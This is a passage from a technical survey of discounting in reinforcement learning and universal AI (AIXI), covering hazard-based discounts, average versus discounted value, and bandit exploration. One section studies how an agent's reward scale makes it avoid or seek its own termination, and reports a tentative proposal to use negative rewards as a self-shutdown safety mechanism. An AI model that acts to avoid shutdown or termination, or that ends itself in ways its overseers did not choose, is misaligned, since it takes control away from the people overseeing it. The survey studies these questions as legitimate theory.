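The curve falls more slowly than any exponential in the long run because interactions with a high hazard usually end early. An interaction that has lasted a long time probably has a low hazard, so the longer it has lasted, the less likely it is to end the next day.

An agent that reaches time $k$ has learned something about its hazard. By Bayes' rule, its belief about $\lambda$ is again an exponential distribution, but the mean is now $\kappa/(1+\kappa k)$. Its probability of surviving until a later time $t$ is

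$$P(T \ge t \mid T \ge k) = \frac{1+\kappa k}{1+\kappa t}.$$

These weights are proportional to the original ones, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem the agent is time consistent. An agent that restarts the curve uses $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$ instead. At every step, it goes back to its original belief about the hazard and ignores that it has survived.

An agent with $\kappa = 0.2$ that restarts the curve on day 30 takes 100 dollars that day over 110 dollars on day 31. If it updates instead, its expected hazard has fallen from 0.2 per day to about 0.03. The later payment is then worth $110 \times 7/7.2 \approx 107$ dollars, so the agent waits, as it had planned on day 0.

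Schultheis and colleagues present uncertainty about the hazard as a reason for preference reversals. This uncertainty explains why a person asked today might take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow and still prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, which is a failure of stationarity in Halevy's terms. But the ratio between the discount weights on two given payments never changes as their dates approach, so the uncertainty doesn't explain why someone would change their mind about which to take, which is a failure of consistency. Restarting the discount curve at each decision would be reasonable only if the hazard were new each time, for example if a different person made each promise.

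The exponential prior gives so much probability to hazards near zero that the expected lifetime is infinite. Schultheis and colleagues therefore use a gamma prior with shape parameter $\alpha_0$ and rate parameter $\beta_0$, so the survival probability is $(1+t/\beta_0)^{-\alpha_0}$. The exponential prior is the case $\alpha_0 = 1$. If rewards are bounded, the value is finite whenever $\alpha_0 > 1$. Lattimore and Hutter suggested the same change to make hyperbolic weights summable.

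Power discounting by absolute age is also a special case. With $\beta_0 = 1$ and time 0 at the first step, the survival probability at step $t$ is $t^{-\alpha_0}$. The quadratic discount arises from a similar prior in discrete time. Let $q$ be the unknown probability of surviving each step, with prior density $2(1-q)$. The probability of reaching step $t$ is then

$$\int_0^1 q^{\,t-1}\, 2(1-q)\,dq = \frac{2}{t(t+1)}.$$

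On this interpretation, the effective horizon grows because each step the agent survives is evidence that the risk of the interaction ending is low. The step counter records how much of this evidence the agent has, so resetting the counter discards the evidence and makes the agent short-sighted again.

### Discounts that depend on the state and the action

If the risk of stopping depends on what the agent does, each action needs its own discount factor. The factor $\gamma(s,a)$ is the probability that the interaction continues after action $a$ in state $s$, and the weight of a later reward is the product of the factors along the way. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes a formalism proposed by Martha White in 2017 that gives every transition its own discount factor, at most 1. A factor of 0 marks the end of an episode, so one definition covers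 tasks that end and tasks that continue.

Pitis reaches a similar formula without mentioning survival. He starts from seven axioms about how a rational agent ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy. The first four are standard axioms of expected utility theory, which imply that the agent maximises the expectation of some utility. The fifth is that actions the agent will never have occasion to take don't matter. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank later policies the same way before and after it takes an action. The seventh is that what the agent does after $n$ steps matters less and less as $n$ grows. Pitis also assumes that preferences depend only on the current state, so including power discounting would require making the agent's age part of the state.

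The axioms imply that the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$ has the form

$$U(s, a\pi) = R(s,a) + \gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\pi)\big].$$

The main step uses dynamic consistency, which requires that, once the state and action are fixed, the utilities before and after the action rank all later policies the same way, including random mixtures of them. Two expected utilities can only do this if the one before the action is a constant plus a positive multiple of the one after it. The constant is the reward $R(s,a)$, and the multiple is the discount $\gamma(s,a)$, which can differ between actions.

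For example, suppose an agent can cross either a good bridge that holds with probability 0.9 or a bad one that holds with probability 0.5. If the best policy on the other side is worth 10 and a poor one is worth 2, crossing the good bridge is worth 9 or 1.8, depending on which policy follows, and crossing the bad one is worth 5 or 1. Now suppose a designer uses $\gamma = 0.9$ for both bridges and adds a penalty of 4 for the bad one. The bad bridge followed by the best policy is then worth $0.9 \times 10 - 4 = 5$, which is correct. But the bad bridge followed by the poor policy is worth $0.9 \times 2 - 4 = -2.2$ instead of 1. If staying at home is worth 0, the model wrongly ranks staying at home above crossing the bad bridge and following the poor policy.

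Pitis proves that such a correction always exists. For any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, one can choose rewards so that the optimal policy, and any single deviation from it, has the correct value. This is enough for an agent that acts optimally, but a learning agent spends much of its time comparing suboptimal policies, which the model may rank incorrectly.

His axioms also allow $\gamma(s,a)$ to exceed 1 in some states, as long as later consequences shrink in the long run. A loop with factors 1.2 and 0.5 is acceptable, since each round multiplies the weight by 0.6. Earlier economists had ruled out factors above 1 by requiring a bounded utility for every sequence of states and actions, including one that repeats the same action in the same state forever. Pitis replies that many such sequences can't occur, just as a chess player can't make the same pawn move over and over. Since a probability of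 survival can't exceed 1, his framework is more general than the survival interpretation.

*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to choose a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. The purpose is to make learning more reliable, not to represent dangers. The agent estimates the value of a state from its own estimate for the next one, so errors accumulate over long horizons. A lower discount factor limits these errors but makes the agent neglect later rewards, and the best compromise may differ between states.

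Training the discount network to reduce the mismatch between successive value estimates fails, because the network can do this by making the estimates depend less on the next state, without learning anything about the task. When Wang and colleagues trained it this way on a simulated navigation task, its discount barely varied across states, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. AdaGamma instead compares the one-step estimate with rewards over several steps, discounted at a separate reference rate, so the network can't reduce the mismatch simply by lowering its discount. This raised the standard deviation to about 0.022.

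If the value estimates were exact for the reference rate, that rate would be the best choice in every state, apart from the effect of the extra penalties used in training. The differences in the learned discounts between states therefore mostly reflect how reliable the estimates are, so the discounts should not be read as probabilities of survival.

Wang and colleagues tested AdaGamma with two standard learning algorithms, SAC and PPO. On a simulated humanoid robot, the SAC agent scored about 5,371 with a fixed discount and 6,908 with AdaGamma. A simpler method that adapts the discount to the agent's uncertainty scored 6,606, achieving about four fifths of AdaGamma's gain. On the navigation task, AdaGamma raised the reward from 22.6 to 26.3 with PPO but only from 27.8 to 28.3 with SAC. Measured unsafe behaviour under SAC fell from 52.5 to 29.4, though the spread between runs was larger than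 this difference. Wang and colleagues also report a significant improvement over a SAC baseline in a four-week live test at JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company. Their mathematical guarantees assume that each state's discount is fixed, so they do not cover learning it.

### Environments that may stop producing percepts

AIXI's mixture includes environments that may stop by themselves. In such an environment, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying at that step:

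$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

An agent that receives no percept has no history to act on, so the interaction is over. The risk of this happening can depend on the entire history and the latest action, which makes it more general than any of the discounts above.

The Bellman equation still defines a value if some probability is missing, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call the recursive value. It counts every reward that the agent receives before the stop and nothing afterwards. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon was different. This iterative value sums the rewards over whole histories of length $m$ and then lets $m$ grow:

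$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{t:m}}\left(\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k r_k\right)\nu(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}\,a_{t:m}).$$

If the environment stops before step $m$, that history contributes nothing to the sum, so even the rewards the agent received before the stop are not counted. Leike and Hutter say that the iterative value conditions on surviving for ever. More precisely, it is the probability of surviving for ever multiplied by the expected discounted reward given survival. A conditional expectation would not include that probability.

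In their example, action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1 and the environment then stops. Action $\beta$ gives a small reward $\varepsilon$ followed by 0 for ever. The recursive value favours $\alpha$, but the iterative value of $\alpha$ is 0, so an agent that maximises iterative value takes $\beta$. If there is a constant risk of stopping, no policy can survive for ever, so every policy has an iterative value of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Only the recursive value agrees with the survival interpretation of discounting.

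If the environment is certain never to stop, the two values are equal. The difference matters for AIXI, whose mixture always has some probability missing. Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive value because it is easier to compute, and don't take a position on whether real environments can end. The recursive sum of rewards can only grow as it includes more steps, so a program can approximate it from below, whereas the iterative sum can fall when histories end. A program using the recursive value can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the actions of a nearly optimal AIXI. For some versions of the universal prior, no program can do this with the iterative value. Leike notes that this disadvantage disappears if the agent has a fixed finite lifetime.

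### Death and the range of rewards

Martin and colleagues prove that, for the recursive value, a missing percept is equivalent to entering a state with no exit where every reward is 0. The agent therefore treats death as a reward of 0 per step, even though nobody specified that reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if any other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, death is the best outcome, and the agent seeks it whenever it can.

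Adding a constant $d$ to all rewards can change the ranking of policies here, because the agent collects the constant only while it is alive. The value of a policy $\pi$ changes by $d\,A^\pi$, where

$$A^\pi = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k\,P^\pi(\text{the percept at step } k \text{ arrives})$$

is the share of the discount weight that the agent expects to live through. A negative $d$ therefore costs long-lived policies more than short-lived ones.

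The table compares three options under a geometric discount with $\gamma = 0.9$. The risky option has a 20% chance of stopping at each step, before the reward arrives.

| Option | $A^\pi$ | Rewards in $[0,1]$ | Minus 1, death still worth 0 | Minus 1, death worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, 0.3 per step | 1 | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Risky, 0.8 per step | 0.29 | 0.23 | −0.06 | −0.77 |
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

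Subtracting 1 from the rewards reverses the entire ranking. If the designer adds an explicit death state and subtracts 1 from its reward as well, the original ranking returns. The ranking reverses because death's reward stays at 0 while every other reward falls by 1.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this effect as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to shut itself down as soon as it could, before it became dangerous. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a risk and that designing a safe way for it to end itself is hard. The mechanism also depends on the agent continuing to treat its end as a reward of 0.

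If the agent doesn't know its environment, its belief about death changes as it survives. Suppose it starts with equal weight on an environment with a 10% risk of death per step and a safe one that is otherwise identical. After 50 steps, the risky environment has only about 0.5% of the weight, since $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. Martin and colleagues prove that surviving a risk always shifts weight toward safer environments, and that AIXI's estimated probability of dying at the next step goes to zero along its actual path. The agent can never observe its own death, which would be the strongest evidence against the safe environment.

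Bayes' rule is working correctly here, because few agents in the risky environment live long enough to become confident, but those that do underestimate the risk they face. Even after surviving for a long time, AIXI may still consider stepping off a cliff deadly, because if it has never done so, it has no evidence about what would happen.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability represents death, since they know of no strong argument that it matches an agent's actual chance of dying. It may only mean that some of the candidate programs have stopped making predictions. On this view, the agent doesn't know what comes next, and Wyeth and Hutter's rule of assuming the worst possible continuation is a form of caution. The rule also gives the recursive value if the lowest possible reward is 0.

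The two interpretations give different values when the lowest reward is not 0. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a one-half chance of stopping the environment first. The discount is $2^{-t}$. If stopping is death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If stopping is ignorance and rewards are never below 1, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and is the better choice.

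Under the ignorance interpretation, subtracting 1 from all rewards also lowers the reward in the worst continuation by 1 per step, so no ranking changes. Whether the agent appears to want to live or die therefore depends on how we interpret the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. Another option is to rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which removes the possibility of stopping.

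### Discounting as pure time preference

A discount need not represent a danger, since an agent may simply prefer to have its reward sooner, which economists call pure time preference. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares how biology, psychology, economics and machine learning treat discounting, and distinguishes three origins. The first is pure time preference. The second is the risk that the agent can't collect the reward, either because the agent dies or because the reward spoils. The third is a change in the standard used to measure the reward. For example, inflation reduces the value of a fixed payment, and in a growing population a child born later makes up a smaller share of the whole.

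They consider hazard the most important of the three, but the risk of death alone can't explain how strongly people and animals discount. According to the studies they cite, the discount rates predicted from mortality are 10 to 100 times smaller than the observed ones. Other hazards can explain part of the difference, since a promised reward may not arrive even if the agent survives. Slow reward growth may also make an agent look impatient. In their framework, an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the agent's discount rate, so slow growth can end the wait just as strong discounting can.

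A reward that grows by the same amount each year grows by $1/t$ of its size in year $t$. An agent with a constant discount rate of 5% a year should collect it after 20 years. An observer would see the agent wait for 20 years and then stop waiting, although its discount rate never changed. To infer the discount rate from this behaviour, the observer has to know how the reward grows. Even then, the observer can't tell from the rate alone where the discounting comes from.

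Designers of artificial agents often have no hazard in mind either. Schultheis and colleagues mention that a robot should take short routes to save time and energy, a reason to prefer early rewards even if it is certain to keep running. Wang and colleagues treat the discount as part of the task when the aim is to maximize a discounted sum, and as a tool for reducing errors when the aim is to maximize undiscounted reward.

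An impatient agent and one that expects to stop make the same choices as long as the agent can't affect or learn about the hazard. They behave differently when the agent can reduce the hazard. Suppose both use $\gamma = 0.99$, and a repair would cut the risk of stopping from 1% to 0.5% per step. An agent whose discount represents this risk would double its expected lifetime from 100 to 200 steps, so it should accept the repair even if it must give up almost half of its reward per step. An agent whose discount is pure impatience faces no such risk and should give up nothing. If the designer represents a real and avoidable danger only by a fixed $\gamma$, the agent won't give up any reward for the repair either, because its model doesn't include the repair's effect on the danger.

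## Discounted value and average reward on arbitrary reward sequences

A designer who has no hazard in mind and no reason to prefer early rewards may want no discount at all. The main alternative is to judge a policy by its average reward. If a policy earns the rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$, its average over the first $m$ steps and the limit of this average are

$$U_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i, \qquad U_\infty = \lim_{m\to\infty} U_m.$$

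The average reward does not require choosing a $\gamma$. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) recommends it for continuing tasks, which have no natural end. With discounting, the solution can depend on where the agent starts, and raising $\gamma$ to make the agent more far-sighted makes learning slower and less stable.

In general environments, however, an agent that maximises average reward may put off acting for ever, and the average may have no limit.

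### Immortal agents are lazy

Hutter's example of endless postponement goes back to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, from 2000. An agent that works for $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row, with reward 0 each day, may then take $l$ days of holiday, with reward 1 each day. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Splitting up the work lowers the total reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the case of an agent that alternates two days of work with four days off, and so rests on only two thirds of its days.

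With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the agent works for the first 100. A longer lifetime delays the holiday, and in the limit the agent works forever and earns nothing. Hutter sums this up by saying that immortal agents are lazy. He expects AIXI to discover the rule after some trial and error and then probably fail in the same way.

This failure comes from taking the limit of the best finite plans. An agent that maximises $U_\infty$ directly can do well by working 1 day and resting 1, then working 2 and resting 4, then working 3 and resting 9, and so on. After $n$ rounds, the share of days spent on holiday is $(2n+1)/(2n+4)$, which is 0.875 after ten rounds and approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

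Even $U_\infty$ can fail when a choice is permanent. Change the waiting problem so that an agent that first takes action $b$ at step $k$ receives $(k-1)/k$ at that step and at every later one. Its average reward is then $(k-1)/k$. Waiting one more step always raises this average, and the reward lost by waiting doesn't affect it, so the agent never takes $b$ and receives 0. In the original version, which gives a single reward, every policy has an average of 0, so $U_\infty$ doesn't distinguish between them. With a finite lifetime $m$, the best time to act is step $\sqrt{m+1}$, for example step 100 for a lifetime of 9,999, but this step also grows without bound as $m$ increases. Discounting agents do act, at the same steps as in the original problem.

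The agent can wait without lowering $U_\infty$ because no finite stretch of rewards affects it. A policy that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 from then on has an average of 1, just like a policy that earns 1 from the start. In some MDPs, the differential gain can break such ties by adding up how far each reward lies above or below the long-run average. It is −1,000,000 for the policy that starts late and 0 for the other. But *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* objects that in general environments this sum may oscillate. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the running sum alternates between 1/2 and 0 forever.

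### Averages that never settle

The average may also oscillate forever. Suppose the rewards come in runs that double in length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. The average is exactly 1/3 after every run of 0s. It is 5/7 after the second run of 1s and 21/31 after the third, and it approaches 2/3 after later runs of 1s. The average keeps swinging between these levels, and each swing takes twice as long as the one before.

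Research on MDPs can usually avoid this problem. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a policy's long-run average as a limit superior, which is the highest level the average keeps coming back to. It also assumes the MDP is weakly communicating, so that the best long-run average is the same from every state. The definition covers only policies that choose each action based only on the current state. In a finite MDP, the average of such a policy converges, so the limit superior is the limit.

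Policies that depend on the history have no such guarantee. *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) uses an MDP with one state and two actions, with costs 1 and 0. A policy that chooses between them on a fixed schedule can produce any sequence of 0s and 1s, including the one with doubling runs. A learning agent's actions always depend on its history, so restricting the environment to a simple MDP doesn't by itself ensure that the agent's average reward converges.

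The limit superior gives every sequence a value, even when its average reward has no limit, but that value is debatable. The sequence with doubling runs gets 2/3, which ranks it above a steady reward of 0.6, although the agent's average is below 0.6 most of the time. The limit inferior gives it 1/3 and reverses the ranking.

### The same rewards under different discounts

Hutter compares $U_\infty$ with the limit of the discounted value as the agent ages:

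$$V_t = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma_i r_i, \qquad V_\infty = \lim_{t\to\infty} V_t.$$

The average covers rewards up to step $m$, while the discounted value covers rewards from step $t$ onward. The discount function stays the same throughout. Fixing the starting step and letting $\gamma$ approach 1 gives a different limit, which for bounded rewards exists exactly when the average converges, as Bishop and colleagues recall. Hutter treats the rewards as one fixed sequence, assumes nothing about the environment that produced them, and says his main theorems extend to random rewards.

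The table covers four reward sequences, the first three of which are Hutter's. Where a quantity has no limit, the table gives the two levels between which it swings in the long run.

| Rewards | Average | Geometric ($\gamma=0.9$) | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | 0.474 and 0.526 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1/3 and 2/3 | 0 and 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |
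| Changes at steps 2, 4, 16, 256, … | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 |

When rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the geometric value is $1/(1+\gamma)$ before a 1 and $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ before a 0. The two values get closer as $\gamma$ increases, reaching 0.5025 and 0.4975 at $\gamma = 0.99$, but they differ for every $\gamma$ below 1.

Runs that grow by one step each time are much worse for the geometric agent, because eventually every run is longer than the agent's horizon. A run of 44 zeros begins at step 947. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value there is below 0.01, because less than 1% of the remaining weight lies beyond the run. A run of 45 ones begins at step 991, where the value exceeds 0.99. The average reward stays close to one half between these steps. At step 991, the quadratic agent puts half its weight on the next 991 steps, which contain 18 complete runs, so its value is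 also close to one half.

If the runs double in length, neither the average nor the quadratic agent's value converges. At the start of a run of $n$ steps the agent is about $n$ steps old, so half its weight falls on that single run, however old it gets. Under near-harmonic discounting, the weight spreads over more and more runs as the agent ages, and the value converges slowly to one half. At step 1,048,576, where a run of 1s begins, half the weight covers roughly the next 20 runs and the value is about 0.512.

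In the last row, the step number of each reward change is the square of the previous one. These changes are too far apart for the value to converge, even under the near-harmonic discount. An agent can postpone the problem by looking further ahead, but no summable discount with positive weights makes the value converge for every sequence, because the reward can switch each time the remaining weight has fallen to about half of what it was at the previous switch.

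### When one limit implies the other

Whether the two limits go together depends on the ratio $t\gamma_t/\Gamma_t$, which is the agent's age divided by its quasi-horizon. For discount weights that are positive and never increase, Hutter proves three theorems:

- If $t\gamma_t/\Gamma_t$ stays below some constant and $U_m$ converges to $\alpha$, then $V_t$ also converges to $\alpha$.
- If $t\gamma_t/\Gamma_t$ stays above some positive constant and $V_t$ converges to $\alpha$, then $U_m$ also converges to $\alpha$.
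- If both limits exist, they are equal, however the ratio behaves.

| Discount | $t\gamma_t/\Gamma_t$ | Does $U_\infty$ ensure $V_\infty$? | Does $V_\infty$ ensure $U_\infty$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | $(1-\gamma)t \to \infty$ | no | yes |
| Subgeometric | $\approx \sqrt t/2 \to \infty$ | no | yes |
| Quadratic | $t/(t+1) \to 1$ | yes | yes |
| Power | $\to \beta-1$ | yes | yes |
| Near-harmonic | $\approx 1/\ln t \to 0$ | yes | no |

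The conditions on the ratio cannot be weakened. For every non-increasing discount that violates one of them, Hutter constructs a sequence of 0s and 1s for which the first limit exists and the second doesn't.

The proof of the first theorem writes the discounted value as a mixture of averages. Let $\delta_j = \gamma_j - \gamma_{j+1}$ be the drop in weight after step $j$. The weight $\gamma_i$ is the sum of all drops from step $i$ onwards, so one can build the discount function out of flat layers. The layer of height $\delta_j$ gives equal weight to every step up to $j$ and none to later steps. Adding up the rewards layer by layer gives

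$$V_t = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{j=t}^{\infty}\delta_j\,(r_t + \dots + r_j) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{j=t}^{\infty}\delta_j\,\big[\,jU_j - (t-1)U_{t-1}\big].$$

Suppose every average from $U_{t-1}$ onwards lies within $\varepsilon$ of $\alpha$. Replacing each average by $\alpha$ turns the right-hand side into exactly $\alpha$, and the errors add up to at most

$$|V_t - \alpha| \le \left(1 + \frac{2(t-1)\gamma_t}{\Gamma_t}\right)\varepsilon.$$

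The second term arises because the averages include rewards from before step $t$, which the proof has to subtract. This correction is small if the horizon is long compared with the agent's age. Under the quadratic discount, the error is always below $3\varepsilon$, so the value converges whenever the average does. Under the geometric discount with $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is about 190 at step 947. For the runs of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, the average at that step is still 0.012 away from one half, so the bound is greater than 2 and does not constrain a value between 0 and 1.

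For the second theorem, Hutter does the reverse and writes the average as a mixture of discounted values. Here the horizon must not be too long compared with the agent's age, because the proof subtracts rewards that come after the averaging period.

Most discounts satisfy at least one of the two conditions, and for these the third theorem follows directly. The exception is a discount that switches between geometric and near-harmonic stretches, so that the ratio alternately becomes arbitrarily large and arbitrarily small. The error bound above still works at the infinitely many steps where the ratio is moderate. If the average converges to $\alpha$, the value approaches $\alpha$ along those steps, so if the value has a limit, that limit must be $\alpha$.

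All this depends on the weights never increasing. If the weight rises after step $j$, then $\delta_j$ is negative and the formula is no longer a mixture, so the discount can put most of the weight on rewards that aren't typical of the sequence. Hutter's simplest example is the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … with all the weight on even steps. The discounted value is always 0, while the average tends to 1/2.

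Making the weights change gradually doesn't help. Hutter also considers $\gamma_t = (2+\cos(\pi\sqrt{2t}))/t^2$, whose successive weights have a ratio approaching 1. Its waves lengthen in step with the runs of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the 0s always fall where the weight is high and the 1s where it is low. Both limits exist, but the discounted value tends to $1/2 - 1/(2\pi)$, about 0.34, and the average to 1/2. (Hutter gives the discounted limit as $1/2 - 1/\pi$, which would be correct with 1 in place of 2 in the formula for the weights.)

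### The case for power discounting

Power discounting satisfies both conditions, so the average reward converges exactly when the discounted value does. Suppose, for example, that the rewards alternate between runs of 0s and runs of 1s. The average converges if the runs become short compared with the elapsed time, and the discounted value converges if they become short compared with the horizon. These requirements are the same when the horizon is proportional to the elapsed time, as it is under power discounting. If the horizon grows more slowly, the discounted value needs shorter runs to converge than the average does, and if it grows faster, the runs can be longer.

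Hutter prefers power discounting, and the quadratic discount in particular, for this reason and because it needs no time scale fixed in advance. In 2000, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* had already called geometric discounting "no real solution", because it makes the infinite sum finite only by introducing a horizon that must be chosen. Hutter adds that a horizon proportional to age resembles that of people, who at age $k$ seem rarely to plan more than about $k$ years ahead. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter also considered weights of $1/i^2$ more promising than geometric ones for a general measure of intelligence, but then decided not to use a discount.

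In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter grants that a horizon proportional to age might serve all practical needs, but he is uncomfortable with building in any such limit from the beginning. He instead favours the weights $\gamma_t = 2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $t$. Their horizon grows faster than any computable function. However, no program can compute these weights exactly, and they rise and fall as $t$ increases. For example, a short program can print one million, so step 1,000,000 gets far more weight than most of the steps around it. Hutter's theorems about average and discounted value therefore don't cover the discount he preferred in that paper.

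A growing horizon also requires the agent to count time from a fixed starting point, since only a geometric discount can be time consistent without one. The starting value of the count sets a time scale. If the quadratic agent starts counting at 100 instead of 1, its initial half-weight horizon is 100 steps. This effect fades, since the two horizons differ by only 1% at step 10,000, and the starting value doesn't affect any of Hutter's limits. But it can greatly affect the agent's early decisions, some of which are permanent.

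Agreement in the limit doesn't determine those decisions. In the modified waiting problem, where the reward $(k-1)/k$ lasts for ever, the quadratic agent takes $b$ at step 2 and earns 1/2 from then on. Its average and its discounted value both converge to 1/2, as the third theorem requires. For a policy that waits until step 100, both limits are 0.99. By the theorem, the two criteria agree about each reward sequence, but an agent that maximises the discounted value at step 1 need not choose the sequence with the higher limit. The quadratic agent does worse here than the geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.9$, which waits until step 4 and earns 3/4 for ever, because a quadratic agent is very short-sighted in its early steps.

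A temporary loss of reward also doesn't affect the limits. In the experiment by Lamont and colleagues, the agent with power discounting collected less than half of the reward available in 200 steps. If it had then stayed on the long route, its long-run average would still have equalled that of an agent that took this route from the start.

### Rewards that settle within the horizon

Under geometric discounting, $V_\infty$ exists only if the rewards themselves converge, which is a very strong assumption. The Bellman equation for a fixed reward sequence is $V_t = (1-\gamma)r_t + \gamma V_{t+1}$. If $V_t$ converges to $\alpha$, so does $V_{t+1}$, and therefore $r_t$ must too. When rewards are random, the expected reward at each step, as judged from the start, must converge. A slot machine with a fixed payout rate meets this condition, but an environment with a lasting cycle in its expected rewards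 does not, however large $\gamma$ is.

A cycle does little harm if the horizon is long enough to cover many rounds of it. Suppose a solar-powered robot earns 1 at each of the 50 steps of a day and 0 at each of the 50 steps of a night. Its value is $1/(1+\gamma^{50})$ at dawn and $\gamma^{50}/(1+\gamma^{50})$ at dusk:

| $\gamma$ | Half-weight horizon | Value at dusk | Value at dawn |
|---|---|---|---|
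| 0.9 | 7 steps | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 0.377 | 0.623 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 0.488 | 0.512 |

Suppose the robot is offered a permanent switch at dusk to a battery-powered job that gives a reward of 0.4 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ or $\gamma = 0.99$, it accepts and gives up a fifth of its long-run reward to avoid one bad night. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it declines. But if the rewards follow a seasonal cycle of 5,000 good steps followed by 5,000 bad ones, the robot with $\gamma = 0.999$ makes the same mistake at the start of the bad season, when the value of keeping its current job is only 0.007.

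A fixed horizon thus suits only environments whose rewards settle, or average out, on a time scale shorter than that horizon. To choose $\gamma$, the designer has to know the time scale of the slowest change that matters. A quadratic robot that starts at dawn on step 1 values the solar job at 0.31 at its first dusk and accepts the battery job. At its second dusk, at step 151, it values the solar job at 0.42 and declines the battery job. In the seasonal version it makes the same two decisions at steps 5,001 and 15,001. It doesn't need to be told the cycle length, but if the offer comes only once, and early, it makes the same mistake as the geometric robot.

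## Discounting in bandits and Markov decision processes without traps

When an option is available only once, a short-sighted choice can permanently reduce the agent's reward. In bandits and weakly communicating MDPs, the agent can always return to an option it passed over, but the discount still determines whether it ever does.

### What it is worth to try an unknown arm

An arm is an action in a bandit, named after the lever of a slot machine. If the agent knows the average payout of every arm, pulling the best arm at every step is optimal under any discount, because no pull affects later payouts.

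The discount matters once an arm is unknown. Suppose one arm always pays 0.6. The other always pays 1 with prior probability $p$, and otherwise always pays 0. One pull settles which it is. If it pays, the agent stays with it, and if not, the agent goes back to the sure 0.6. Under geometric discounting, trying the unknown arm is worth $p + (1-p) \times 0.6\gamma$, which exceeds 0.6 exactly when

$$p > \frac{0.6\,(1-\gamma)}{1-0.6\,\gamma}.$$

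With $\gamma = 0.9$ this threshold is 0.13. For $p = 0.1$, trying the other arm is worth 0.586, so the agent takes the sure 0.6. It faces the same comparison at every later step, so it never tries the other arm. If that arm's reward is 1, the agent loses 0.4 per step forever, although a single pull would have revealed the higher reward. A larger $\gamma$ lowers the threshold to about 0.015 at 0.99 and 0.0015 at 0.999, but for every $\gamma$ below 1 there are positive values of $p$ at which the agent never tries the other arm.

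Under the quadratic discount, the weight of a single step shrinks relative to the future as the agent ages. With $p = 0.1$, trying at once becomes better than never trying at step 13. But the agent can also try later, so it must compare trying now with trying at the next step. Waiting one step gives up an expected gain of $0.1 \times 0.4\,\gamma_t$. It also delays a 0.9 chance of losing 0.6 to a step with less weight, which reduces the expected loss by $0.9 \times 0.6\,(\gamma_t - \gamma_{t+1})$. The two amounts are equal at step 25, so the agent tries the arm at step 25 or 26. For a general small $p$, it tries at about step $3/p - 5$. It therefore tries every arm that has any chance of being better, though when $p$ is one in a million, it waits about 3 million steps.

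### Learning that stops too early

For geometric discounting, the statistician John Gittins showed in the 1970s that an agent can score each arm separately and pull the one with the highest score. *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) gives this score, the Gittins index, as

$$G = \sup_{\tau} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^k r_k\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^k\right]},$$

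where $k$ counts pulls of the arm and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop pulling it. The index is the best discounted reward per unit of discounted time that the arm can offer, if the agent may quit when it likes. For the unknown arm above, the best rule is to quit after the first pull if it pays nothing and otherwise to continue for ever. This gives

$$G = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-\gamma)},$$

or 0.526 for $p = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. That is far above the arm's expected payout of 0.1, because the agent can quit after one bad pull, but it is still below 0.6.

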